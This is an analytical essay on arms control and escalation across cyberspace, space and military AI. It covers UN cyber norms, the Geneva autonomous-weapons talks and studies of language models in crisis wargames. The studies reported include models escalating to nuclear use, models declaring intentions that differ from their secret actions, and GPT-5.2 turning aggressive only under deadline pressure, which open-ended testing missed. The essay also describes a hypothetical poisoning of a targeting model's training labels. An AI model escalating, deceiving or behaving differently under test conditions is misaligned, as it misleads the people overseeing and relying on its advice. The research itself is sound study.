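Russia first brought information security to the UN General Assembly in 1998, before American strategists called cyberspace a domain. In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, states should not, for example, damage another country's critical infrastructure through its networks, attack its computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory.

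The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015, the same day hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017. The United States and Britain wanted it to confirm that the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber operations. Russia, China and Cuba objected, and Cuba's expert argued that applying the laws of war "would legitimize a scenario of war" in cyberspace. A later group addressed this objection in 2021 by noting that the laws of war apply in armed conflict and adding that recalling their principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict.

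A working group open to all UN members concluded in July 2025 with a consensus report. Its successor, the Global Mechanism, is permanent and has yearly plenary meetings and two smaller groups for particular topics. It also decides by consensus, so any major cyber power can block new rules. The talks have continued, but their main text is still the 2015 list of norms.

Evidence on compliance is mostly discouraging. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including hospital systems. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had got into the networks of energy, transport and water companies, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. That case also shows a gap in the rules, because the norm is against damaging infrastructure and an intruder who only waits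 inside a network has not yet damaged anything.

A narrower agreement worked slightly better for a time. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets online to help their own companies. Security researchers recorded fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, although the decline had begun earlier. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the norms, so they may have prevented some, but they have not stopped the most capable states from carrying out operations they considered important.

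### Vaynman and Volpe's model

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offered an explanation for such failures that doesn't depend on labels. In every arms control deal, each side needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but inspectors who collect it may also learn things that would help their own country in a war. They argue that a deal is possible only if some form of monitoring can detect cheating without revealing too much else.

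Two properties of a technology determine how hard that is. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how countries develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

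Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the country that allows them. Inspecting a drone factory, for example, might reveal commercial secrets and the weak points of many other drones, whereas inspecting a nuclear power station reveals very little about a country's tanks.

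The two properties give four combinations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles in the 1970s | Agreement possible with little or no inspection, as with warships in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear technology under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty | A "dead zone" where agreement is least likely, as with cyber weapons |

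Vaynman and Volpe tested the model on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention was the only real exception to the pattern of arms control failure in the dead zone, and it has serious verification problems.

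Long-range rockets are probably the most persuasive case, because the rivals stayed the same while the technology changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were going into underground silos, while space rockets still left from large, well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Spy satellites had also improved and the nuclear balance had become more equal, so the visible difference between missiles and space rockets can't fully explain the agreement.

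The same method can be applied to the technologies in this debate.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Prospects under the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites | Hard, because a repair craft can also disable a satellite | High, from targeting to shipping and phones | Poor for limits on equipment |
| Malware | Hard, because nobody outside sees the code until someone uses it | High, because it targets the same computers everyone uses | Poor |
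| Autonomous weapons | Easy for a missile, hard for a small commercial drone that can carry explosives | High and rising | Modest for recognisable weapons, poor for converted drones |
| General AI models | Almost impossible from outside, because one model can write memos and rank targets | Very high | Worst |

The first two ratings are Vaynman and Volpe's own, and the last is close to their forecast for AI. They rated drones but not autonomous weapons as such, so the third row extends their method. The ratings also don't capture one problem with autonomous weapons. Even when a drone is obviously military, an inspector can't see from outside whether a person has to approve each attack, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight.

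The forecast for AI rests on weaker evidence than the findings on missiles or ships. Vaynman and Volpe left enabling technologies such as electricity out of their data, and they expect AI to become one. They note that states have never agreed to limit the excluded technologies, but also had little to gain from doing so. AI may be different, since several governments seem to fear what a rival might do with it.

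Their practical advice is to limit behaviour where limiting capabilities is hopeless. The drawback is that other countries can respond only after someone has broken the rule. The 2022 pledge on anti-satellite tests and the cyber norms both follow this approach. Compliance with the pledge is much easier to check than compliance with the norms, because an intruder in a power company's network may leave no public trace.

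### Whether the language of war narrows cooperation

Another explanation, that the vocabulary is to blame, builds on Donald Schön's 1979 argument that some metaphors are "generative", meaning that they define a problem in a way that makes certain solutions look natural. This explanation resembles Branch's theory of the word "cyberspace" but concerns diplomacy. If governments describe a network intrusion as an act of war, the natural response is to identify and punish the attacker, and they pay less attention to the insecure machines that made the attack possible.

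The choice of metaphor can leave out much of what caused a cyberattack. Describing WannaCry as an act of war blames North Korea and treats the affected organisations as its victims. A public health official would also have asked why so many computers were vulnerable. The US National Security Agency had discovered the flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret, but a hacking group stole the agency's information about it and published it. Microsoft released a patch, but many organisations did not install it.

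Other metaphors have led to concrete proposals. CyberGreen, a non-profit organisation, measures insecure servers country by country, much as the World Health Organization tracks risks to health, so that governments can clean up their own networks without accusing anyone of an attack. Each state could also pledge to disclose a certain number of software flaws, as states pledge to cut emissions under the Paris Agreement. An international commission that saw the internet as shared infrastructure proposed in 2017 that nobody should damage its "public core", which includes the systems that route traffic and match names to addresses.

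Vaynman and Volpe's model helps explain why the proposal to disclose flaws would be easier to verify than a promise not to stockpile them. When a government discloses a flaw, the software's maker can confirm it. But nobody can confirm that a government has no secret stockpile without searching its networks, which no intelligence agency would allow.

The collapse of the 2017 talks is the best evidence for the metaphor argument, since Cuba explicitly objected to treating cyberspace as a scene of war. But the objecting governments also thought that a right of self-defence against cyberattacks would favour countries with stronger armed forces, and they would have had that strategic concern however anyone described cyberspace.

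The historical record gives less support to the argument as a general claim. Negotiators discussed battleships and nuclear missiles entirely in the language of war, yet still agreed on detailed limits. The anti-satellite talks failed even though officials still described satellites mainly as support for forces on Earth. In both cases, what each side could see and was willing to show explains the outcome better than the language does. The metaphor matters more earlier, when governments decide which proposals to consider and which ministries to send.

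### Autonomous weapons at the UN

The most developed talks on AI are limited to autonomous weapon systems, which members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been discussing in Geneva since 2014. Governments can add protocols on particular weapons to this 1980 treaty. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair developed a "rolling text", which the group revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

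The experts finished in September 2026 with a report that the United States and Russia had watered down. The convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what to do next. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a year earlier.

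*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a General Assembly committee called for negotiations on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That count is a better guide to support for a treaty than the committee vote, because the resolution asked only for "an instrument", which could be voluntary.

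Neither number mattered much in Geneva, because the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. It was published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", but few people in the room seemed to understand the term.

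The treaty's supporters then made a series of concessions. They accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, and at about two in the morning they were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

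The experts will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems about right, since the talks now have an end date and a text to produce, but any member can still veto a treaty in 2028.

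The arguments in Geneva only partly fit Vaynman and Volpe's model. JURIST reported that Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments wrote the laws of war before machines could choose targets. The dispute was about whether new limits were needed, which had to be settled before how to verify them. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the leading developers of AI weapons, including Russia and the United States, want fewer restrictions. That is a simpler explanation than the difficulty of inspection, although a government that doubts it could catch cheats has another reason to refuse a treaty.

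Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should consider negotiating outside the convention. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after consensus talks disappointed them. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. States could write a treaty on autonomous weapons much faster this way, but at first it would mainly bind the countries least likely to build large numbers of them.

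Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of military AI. The Maven Smart System, for example, would fall outside it because an officer orders each strike the system proposes, even if the officer reviews the proposal only briefly. Rules on a weapon's design would also do little about other concerns that *Stop Saying “AI”* raises about this kind of software, including that people may trust its output too readily and that it may encourage them to act when waiting would be better.

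### Summits, resolutions and the two presidents

Broader talks on military AI have produced only voluntary texts. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. Support may have fallen partly because the texts had become more specific, although relations among the major powers had also worsened.

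The United States had issued its own political declaration in 2023, which more than 50 countries joined. These countries promise that their armed forces will follow good practice, such as testing systems properly and training the people who use them, but they do not have to accept inspections.

In December 2024 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on "artificial intelligence in the military domain", with only Russia and North Korea voting against. "Military domain" here means military uses as opposed to civilian ones, not a warfighting domain. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views. It was easy to support because it did not require any of them to give up a system.

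Russia has been more active on civilian AI. In November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft leaves out military uses and goes to the full Assembly in December. Separating civilian from military uses makes diplomatic sense, but the same models serve both, as Vaynman and Volpe's measure of distinguishability would suggest.

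In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It is the most important understanding on AI between the United States and China, and one of the narrowest. They did not sign a treaty, define "control" or arrange verification. Still, the statement was clear about one use of AI, and it was easy to agree on because neither government wanted a computer to start a nuclear war.

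Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in 2026 but put less in writing. After a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included this. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's account referred more vaguely to keeping AI under human control, and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing them.

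Bessent's version would go far beyond the Lima statement because it would cover every military decision, not only nuclear launch. Until the governments write it down, it is unclear whether a person would have to approve each strike or only switch a system on. For now, the Lima statement that Biden made is the firmer commitment, though a later president can easily drop it.

### What each framing makes negotiable

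The four framings of AI point diplomats towards different things to limit.

| Framing | What states would negotiate over | Closest existing example | Main difficulty in checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | Conduct, such as attacks on civilian AI systems | The 2015 cyber norms | Proving who did it |
| Enabling technology | Particular uses, such as nuclear launch decisions | The 2024 Lima statement | Seeing inside command systems |
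| Type of force | Weapons and how much human control they need | The Geneva talks | Software that can change after inspection |
| Strategic asset | Computing power, such as chips and data centres | No arms control agreement so far | Learning what a data centre is computing |

Calling AI a domain would probably lead to talks that closely resemble those on cyberspace and overlap heavily with them. For example, an attack that corrupts a hospital's AI system already falls under the cyber norm on critical infrastructure. Diplomats might gain a new forum, but they would face the same problems of attribution and consensus there.

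If militaries treat AI as an enabling technology, a general limit on it looks as odd as a general limit on electricity. States can still agree on rules for particular uses without settling what else AI should do, and the Lima statement shows that rivals will sometimes accept such a rule. But they would need a separate agreement for each use, and armed forces keep finding new uses.

Treating AI as a type of force fits traditional arms control best, because diplomats can define a weapon and write a protocol about it. This helps explain why the only talks with a draft text are about autonomous weapons. A ban on weapons designed to attack people without human approval would at least give armies a clear rule for their own engineers and lawyers, even if foreign inspectors could not fully check compliance.

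Computing power is the least explored option. The largest data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Two governments could in principle count these sites, or the advanced chips inside them, much as governments once counted missile silos. But a silo has one purpose, while the same data centre may be used both to design medicines and to rank military targets. A limit on total computing power would remove the need to know how each centre is used, but it would also restrict civilian work such as designing medicines. Closer inspections would face the disclosure problem in its worst form, because the same buildings would hold military secrets and some of the most valuable commercial ones.

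## Escalation in cyberspace, in space and with AI

A crisis escalates when violence intensifies or spreads, for example from computer networks to airstrikes. Calling something a warfighting domain could make escalation more likely by leading lawyers to apply the law of armed conflict to it, allies to extend their defence guarantees to it, officials to set thresholds for retaliation, and commanders to operate in it every day. All four have happened in cyberspace, yet cyber operations have seldom led to violence.

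### Law, alliances and thresholds

The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence after an "armed attack", and domain status doesn't change what counts as one. Lawyers look mainly at an attack's effects. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a general view that a cyber operation must have physical effects before it justifies self-defence, although newer legal guidance suggests that severe disruption of infrastructure might be enough.

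NATO has a similar threshold. Under Article 5 of its treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary". In September 2014, two years before they recognised cyberspace as a domain, the allies declared that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5 and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that a series of smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. They recognised space as a domain in 2019 and extended Article 5 to attacks on space systems in June 2021. Recognising space as a domain may have made it easier to extend Article 5 there, but the allies clearly didn't need that step for cyberspace.

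NATO allies have never invoked Article 5 over a cyberattack. In 2022 Iranian hackers shut down many of Albania's government services, and the prime minister considered asking for help under the article but decided against it. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

Governments can base a threshold on the means of attack or on its effects, a distinction that *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 2020) applies to American strategy. The taboo on nuclear weapons is based on means, because even a small nuclear explosion would break it. A rule against killing civilians is based on effects, because it applies whatever the weapon. The United States used a threshold based on effects in its 2018 nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure or on the systems that control nuclear weapons, whether the attack came through a network, from orbit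 or by missile.

### Persistent engagement

For most of the 2010s, Cyber Command held its forces ready for a serious attack and otherwise did fairly little outside American networks. *Ten Years In* (Schneider, Goldman and Warner, 2020) describes why this changed. From about 2013, Iran, North Korea, China and Russia became bolder. Their attacks included wiping a casino company's data and interfering in the 2016 election. None was serious enough for the United States to answer with armed force, so the threat of retaliation did little to stop them.

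In 2018 the command adopted a strategy of "persistent engagement", which meant operating against foreign hackers continuously instead of waiting for a major attack. Paul Nakasone, then its commander, called this a change from a "response force" to a "persistence force". Under a related Pentagon policy, "defend forward", the military was to disrupt hostile activity at its source, usually in foreign networks.

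The domain label probably made this strategy easier to justify by analogy with older domains. Navies patrol the sea in peacetime, and the command's stated goal of "cyberspace superiority" resembles the older idea of air superiority. But the label was also compatible with the earlier policy of restraint. The Pentagon already treated cyberspace as a domain in those years, and the strategy changed only after the attacks of 2013 to 2016.

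Schneider sees a tension in the new approach. The United States needs other countries to treat its daily operations in their networks as too minor to answer with violence, but it also needs them to believe that it would severely punish a major cyberattack on Americans. Schneider suggests, among other things, that the United States promise not to be the first to launch a strategic cyberattack, which would make its position less hypocritical.

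### Surveys and wargames on cyberattacks

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people respond to an attack's effects or to its means. They describe the experiment on Good Authority, a political science site. Almost 1,100 Americans each read about an attack on critical infrastructure. The researchers varied whether it was a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack, and how much harm it did.

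When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents supported responding with airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear. The number of deaths was similar, so the means of attack mattered. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may not be able to picture a deadly cyberattack, or may doubt that anyone can identify the attacker. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper on covert attacks, says the reason is still unclear.

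In another experiment, *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023), Americans generally favoured answering a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but were more willing to go further when the initial attack caused more deaths and economic damage.

Wargames with experts have produced similar results. Kreps and Schneider report that in crisis games, American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any size than to respond with military force. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes games in which players representing China preferred to wait, gather intelligence and use diplomacy. In a survey of 800 people linked to those games, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose mild diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanted a more aggressive response.

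Cyber operations are more worrying when nuclear weapons are involved. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable, and others were in both positions or neither. Teams that could hack the enemy posed the bigger danger, because they became overconfident and attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively. Teams that feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but they were more inclined to give launch authority to lower-level commanders or to automate it.

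### Why cyber operations rarely escalate

The record of real incidents supports the surveys. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen studied 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them," they wrote, as The Washington Post reported. The lack of deterrence is a difficulty for persistent engagement, which is supposed to make attacks less worthwhile. But Kreps and Schneider told the newspaper that the strategy could work if it disabled hackers' equipment rather than trying to frighten them.

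Cyber operations sometimes replace violence. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off airstrikes at the last moment and approved a cyberattack on a database that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) discusses this case. Trump said that a pilot aboard the drone would have made a big difference. A month earlier, Israel had bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and airstrikes.

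*Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, by Erica and Shawn Lonergan, gives the fullest explanation for the pattern. Cyber operations are secret and easy to deny, so a government that suffers one can take its time or pretend nothing happened. Access to an enemy's network also provides valuable intelligence, and an attacker who breaks something is likely to lose that access. Serious attacks take long preparation and may fail, so they are a poor way to respond to a sudden provocation.

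They make one important exception, for intrusions into the digital systems that some conventional and nuclear forces now share. An intruder who only wants to spy on a conventional headquarters might appear to be preparing to disable the nuclear forces. The victim might then feel pressure to act before losing control of its weapons.

Other researchers doubt that the record of restraint will hold in a serious crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyber operations release pressure in quiet periods by giving leaders nonlethal options. When war seems close, however, the same capabilities may tempt a leader to strike first, since a surprise attack on networks works best before the enemy has fixed its vulnerabilities. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points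 out that nobody has seen such operations used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Most of the incident data therefore comes from conditions in which Healey and Jervis would expect restraint.

Secrecy, uncertain blame and usually limited damage explain restraint in cyberspace much better than the domain label, which explains little of it. Officials had put cyberspace in the same category as air and sea, which should have made a deadly cyberattack seem comparable to a deadly airstrike, but the American public still reacted more mildly to the cyberattack.

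The words militaries use may still have some effect. Allison and colleagues asked 1,046 Americans in January 2023 to compare possible military strikes that varied in weapon, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. Deaths mattered most, but people preferred cyberattacks to conventional strikes, and conventional strikes to chemical, biological or nuclear ones, even when the other details were the same, so they were reacting partly to the category of weapon. The respondents were judging weapons rather than official classifications, though, so the study doesn't quite test the effect of domain status. A better test would describe the same attack to two groups and tell only one of them that the military considers cyberspace a domain of war.

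### Thinner evidence from space

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on attacks in space, and no state has physically destroyed another's satellite. The most useful case came on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, but the attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

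The operation affected several NATO allies, eight months after NATO had extended Article 5 to space. They publicly blamed Russia in May but did not treat the operation as an armed attack. Russia showed similar restraint later that year. A Russian diplomat warned that Western commercial satellites helping Ukraine could be legitimate targets, but Russia kept jamming signals and did not shoot the satellites down.

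The weapons' properties could explain these cases. The effects of jamming end when the jammer stops, and it's often hard to tell who is responsible. A missile strike is easy to see, and its debris also threatens the attacker. The domain label was the same for both, so it can't explain why states used one and avoided the other.

The most dangerous targets are probably satellites that warn of missile launches. They support both conventional operations and nuclear deterrence, so an attacker that blinded one to protect its conventional missiles might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. This is another example of the Lonergans' exception, and the risk would exist whether or not anyone called space a domain.

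### AI, speed and delegated decisions

AI could cause escalation by leaving people less time to think. If software on both sides detects threats and recommends responses in seconds, each government may feel it has to act before it understands the situation. The danger grows if commanders let the software act alone, as some players in the cyber-nuclear wargame wanted to do with their launch systems.

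In an early experiment on how language models behave in simulated crises, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) recounts that all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. A version of GPT-4 that its developer had not trained with human feedback escalated most. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that most of the models took them.

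Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment with one small model and two changes. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut its average escalation score by up to 48 percent. When they asked it to write down ways to de-escalate before choosing an action, the score fell by 57 percent and the nuclear attacks stopped. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The results do show that users can influence a model's advice, but a hurried or aggressive user could presumably push it toward escalation.

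In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for battlefield use. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

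| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% |

The most worrying result is the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2, because a tester who used only open-ended games would have judged the model safe. It was cautious in those games and lost every one against the other models. When it faced certain defeat at a deadline, it became far more aggressive, and it won most of the games with deadlines.

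The high rate of nuclear use is less informative, because the rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won. Real leaders who used a nuclear weapon would face horrified allies, retaliation and a ruined country. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones tested.

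A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers to 151 scenarios from eight models, including GPT-5.2. In the 76 scenarios about crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, though they threatened nuclear use in 8 to 22 percent. Part of the difference from Payne's result comes from the counting method. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted any game in which nuclear use happened at least once, and even a small chance per turn adds up over twenty turns.

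The larger study also found that the models answered inconsistently. The researchers asked every question five times, and in the crisis scenarios all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 percent). The difference might reflect bias, or just what the models had learned about each country's policy.

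Even the language of the question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear decision in different languages. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. An officer who asks once, in one language, would have no way of knowing that the advice might differ in another.

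### What a military staff would do with the advice

In these experiments the models made the decisions, but a headquarters would normally ask for several options and have officers and lawyers review them. The 2026 studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues also had no human players for comparison. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and according to Payne the models were significantly more aggressive. An aggressive model might still do little harm if its users recognise bad advice.

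*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) offers some evidence that military users can reject wrong advice from AI. The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and let them change their answers. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed it and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for young people with some university education. The researchers estimate that these rates were about 8 and 18 percent in trials where the AI was wrong.

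This is encouraging, but the task is very different from crisis decision-making. The cadets could check the wing shapes themselves, while a staff officer who reads that an enemy is probably bluffing has no picture to check and may have a general who wants an answer in ten minutes. A fair test would give experienced staffs the same crisis with and without a language model, then compare the options they send to their commander.

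### Errors and deception

AI could also cause escalation by being wrong. With older systems, human involvement has both prevented disaster and caused it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because an attack with so few missiles made no sense to him. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the computer system on the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as civilian. Under stress, the crew rejected that information and shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

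An enemy can create such errors deliberately by using decoys or planting false data. The victim then acts on bad information and may not be able to prove the deception. Similarly, the rules of Payne's game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Only the side responsible knew that this was an accident, so the opponent had to decide how to respond to what looked like a deliberate attack. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the rules pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

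### Threatening a rival's AI projects

Attacks on AI itself could also cause escalation, and some strategists want to make the threat of such attacks official policy. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI. The paper argues that any major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI far more capable than people, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that this already roughly describes the situation.

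The sabotage would start with spying and covert interference in a model's training. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centres away from cities, telling rivals in advance which actions would lead to which responses, and allowing some inspection.

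Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argue that the nuclear comparison is weak. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this plan threatens an attack to stop a rival's AI project. Preventive attacks are hard to justify and easy to mistime. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold adds that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is to a breakthrough, so they could miss it or bomb a harmless project. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need perfect information. That is true, but states would still need to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, and both may use the same buildings.

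Secrecy adds a difficulty because, as War on the Rocks points out, cyber capabilities often stop working once the other side learns about them. A country can parade its missiles, but if it reveals how it would sabotage a rival's training run, the rival will fix the weakness.

Iran's responses to attacks on its nuclear programme give some idea of how such a policy might go. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and did not respond with military force. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Israel and a US base. The comparison isn't exact, because Israel had also killed senior commanders, but it suggests that states may tolerate covert sabotage of AI projects without being deterred by it. Bombing data centres would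 be much more likely to start a war.

### A corrupted targeting model

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, Norland and Sudria, are in a naval standoff over an island. Norland's staff use a program that ranks possible targets. Sudrian hackers get into the network where engineers prepare the program's training data and change thousands of labels, so that the next version ranks empty warehouses above missile launchers. An analyst notices two days later. Nobody has died, and Norland's intelligence agencies are 70 percent sure that Sudria was responsible.

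If Norland treats AI as a domain, its officials will probably call this an attack in that domain and turn to the domain's commander, who will have prepared ways to corrupt Sudria's models. Responding in kind would be fairly restrained, and the surveys suggest that the public would support it. Lawyers would probably say that no armed attack had occurred, because there was no physical damage. The main danger is that regular operations against each other's models would leave both sides unsure, during a crisis, whether their own models still worked.

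A military that saw AI as an enabling technology would treat the incident as sabotaged equipment. Engineers would take the program offline and restore an earlier version, while analysts rechecked every target it had recommended since the change. The existing cyber units would hunt for the intruders. This is the least escalatory response, but a technical team might handle the problem without telling the leaders managing the crisis that Sudria had probably tampered with their targeting.

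Viewing AI as a type of force matters most if the same program also guides Norland's attack drones. Their commander would see part of the force as disabled and ground it, and might want to use the unaffected drones before Sudria interfered with them too. But no crew members have died, and the absence of deaths also made restraint easier for Trump in 2019.

Norland could also treat the model as a strategic asset. Its leaders might then threaten Sudria's data centres to deter further attacks. If they carried out the threat with missiles, they would kill people on Sudrian territory in response to altered labels, which would give Sudria a strong claim to self-defence.

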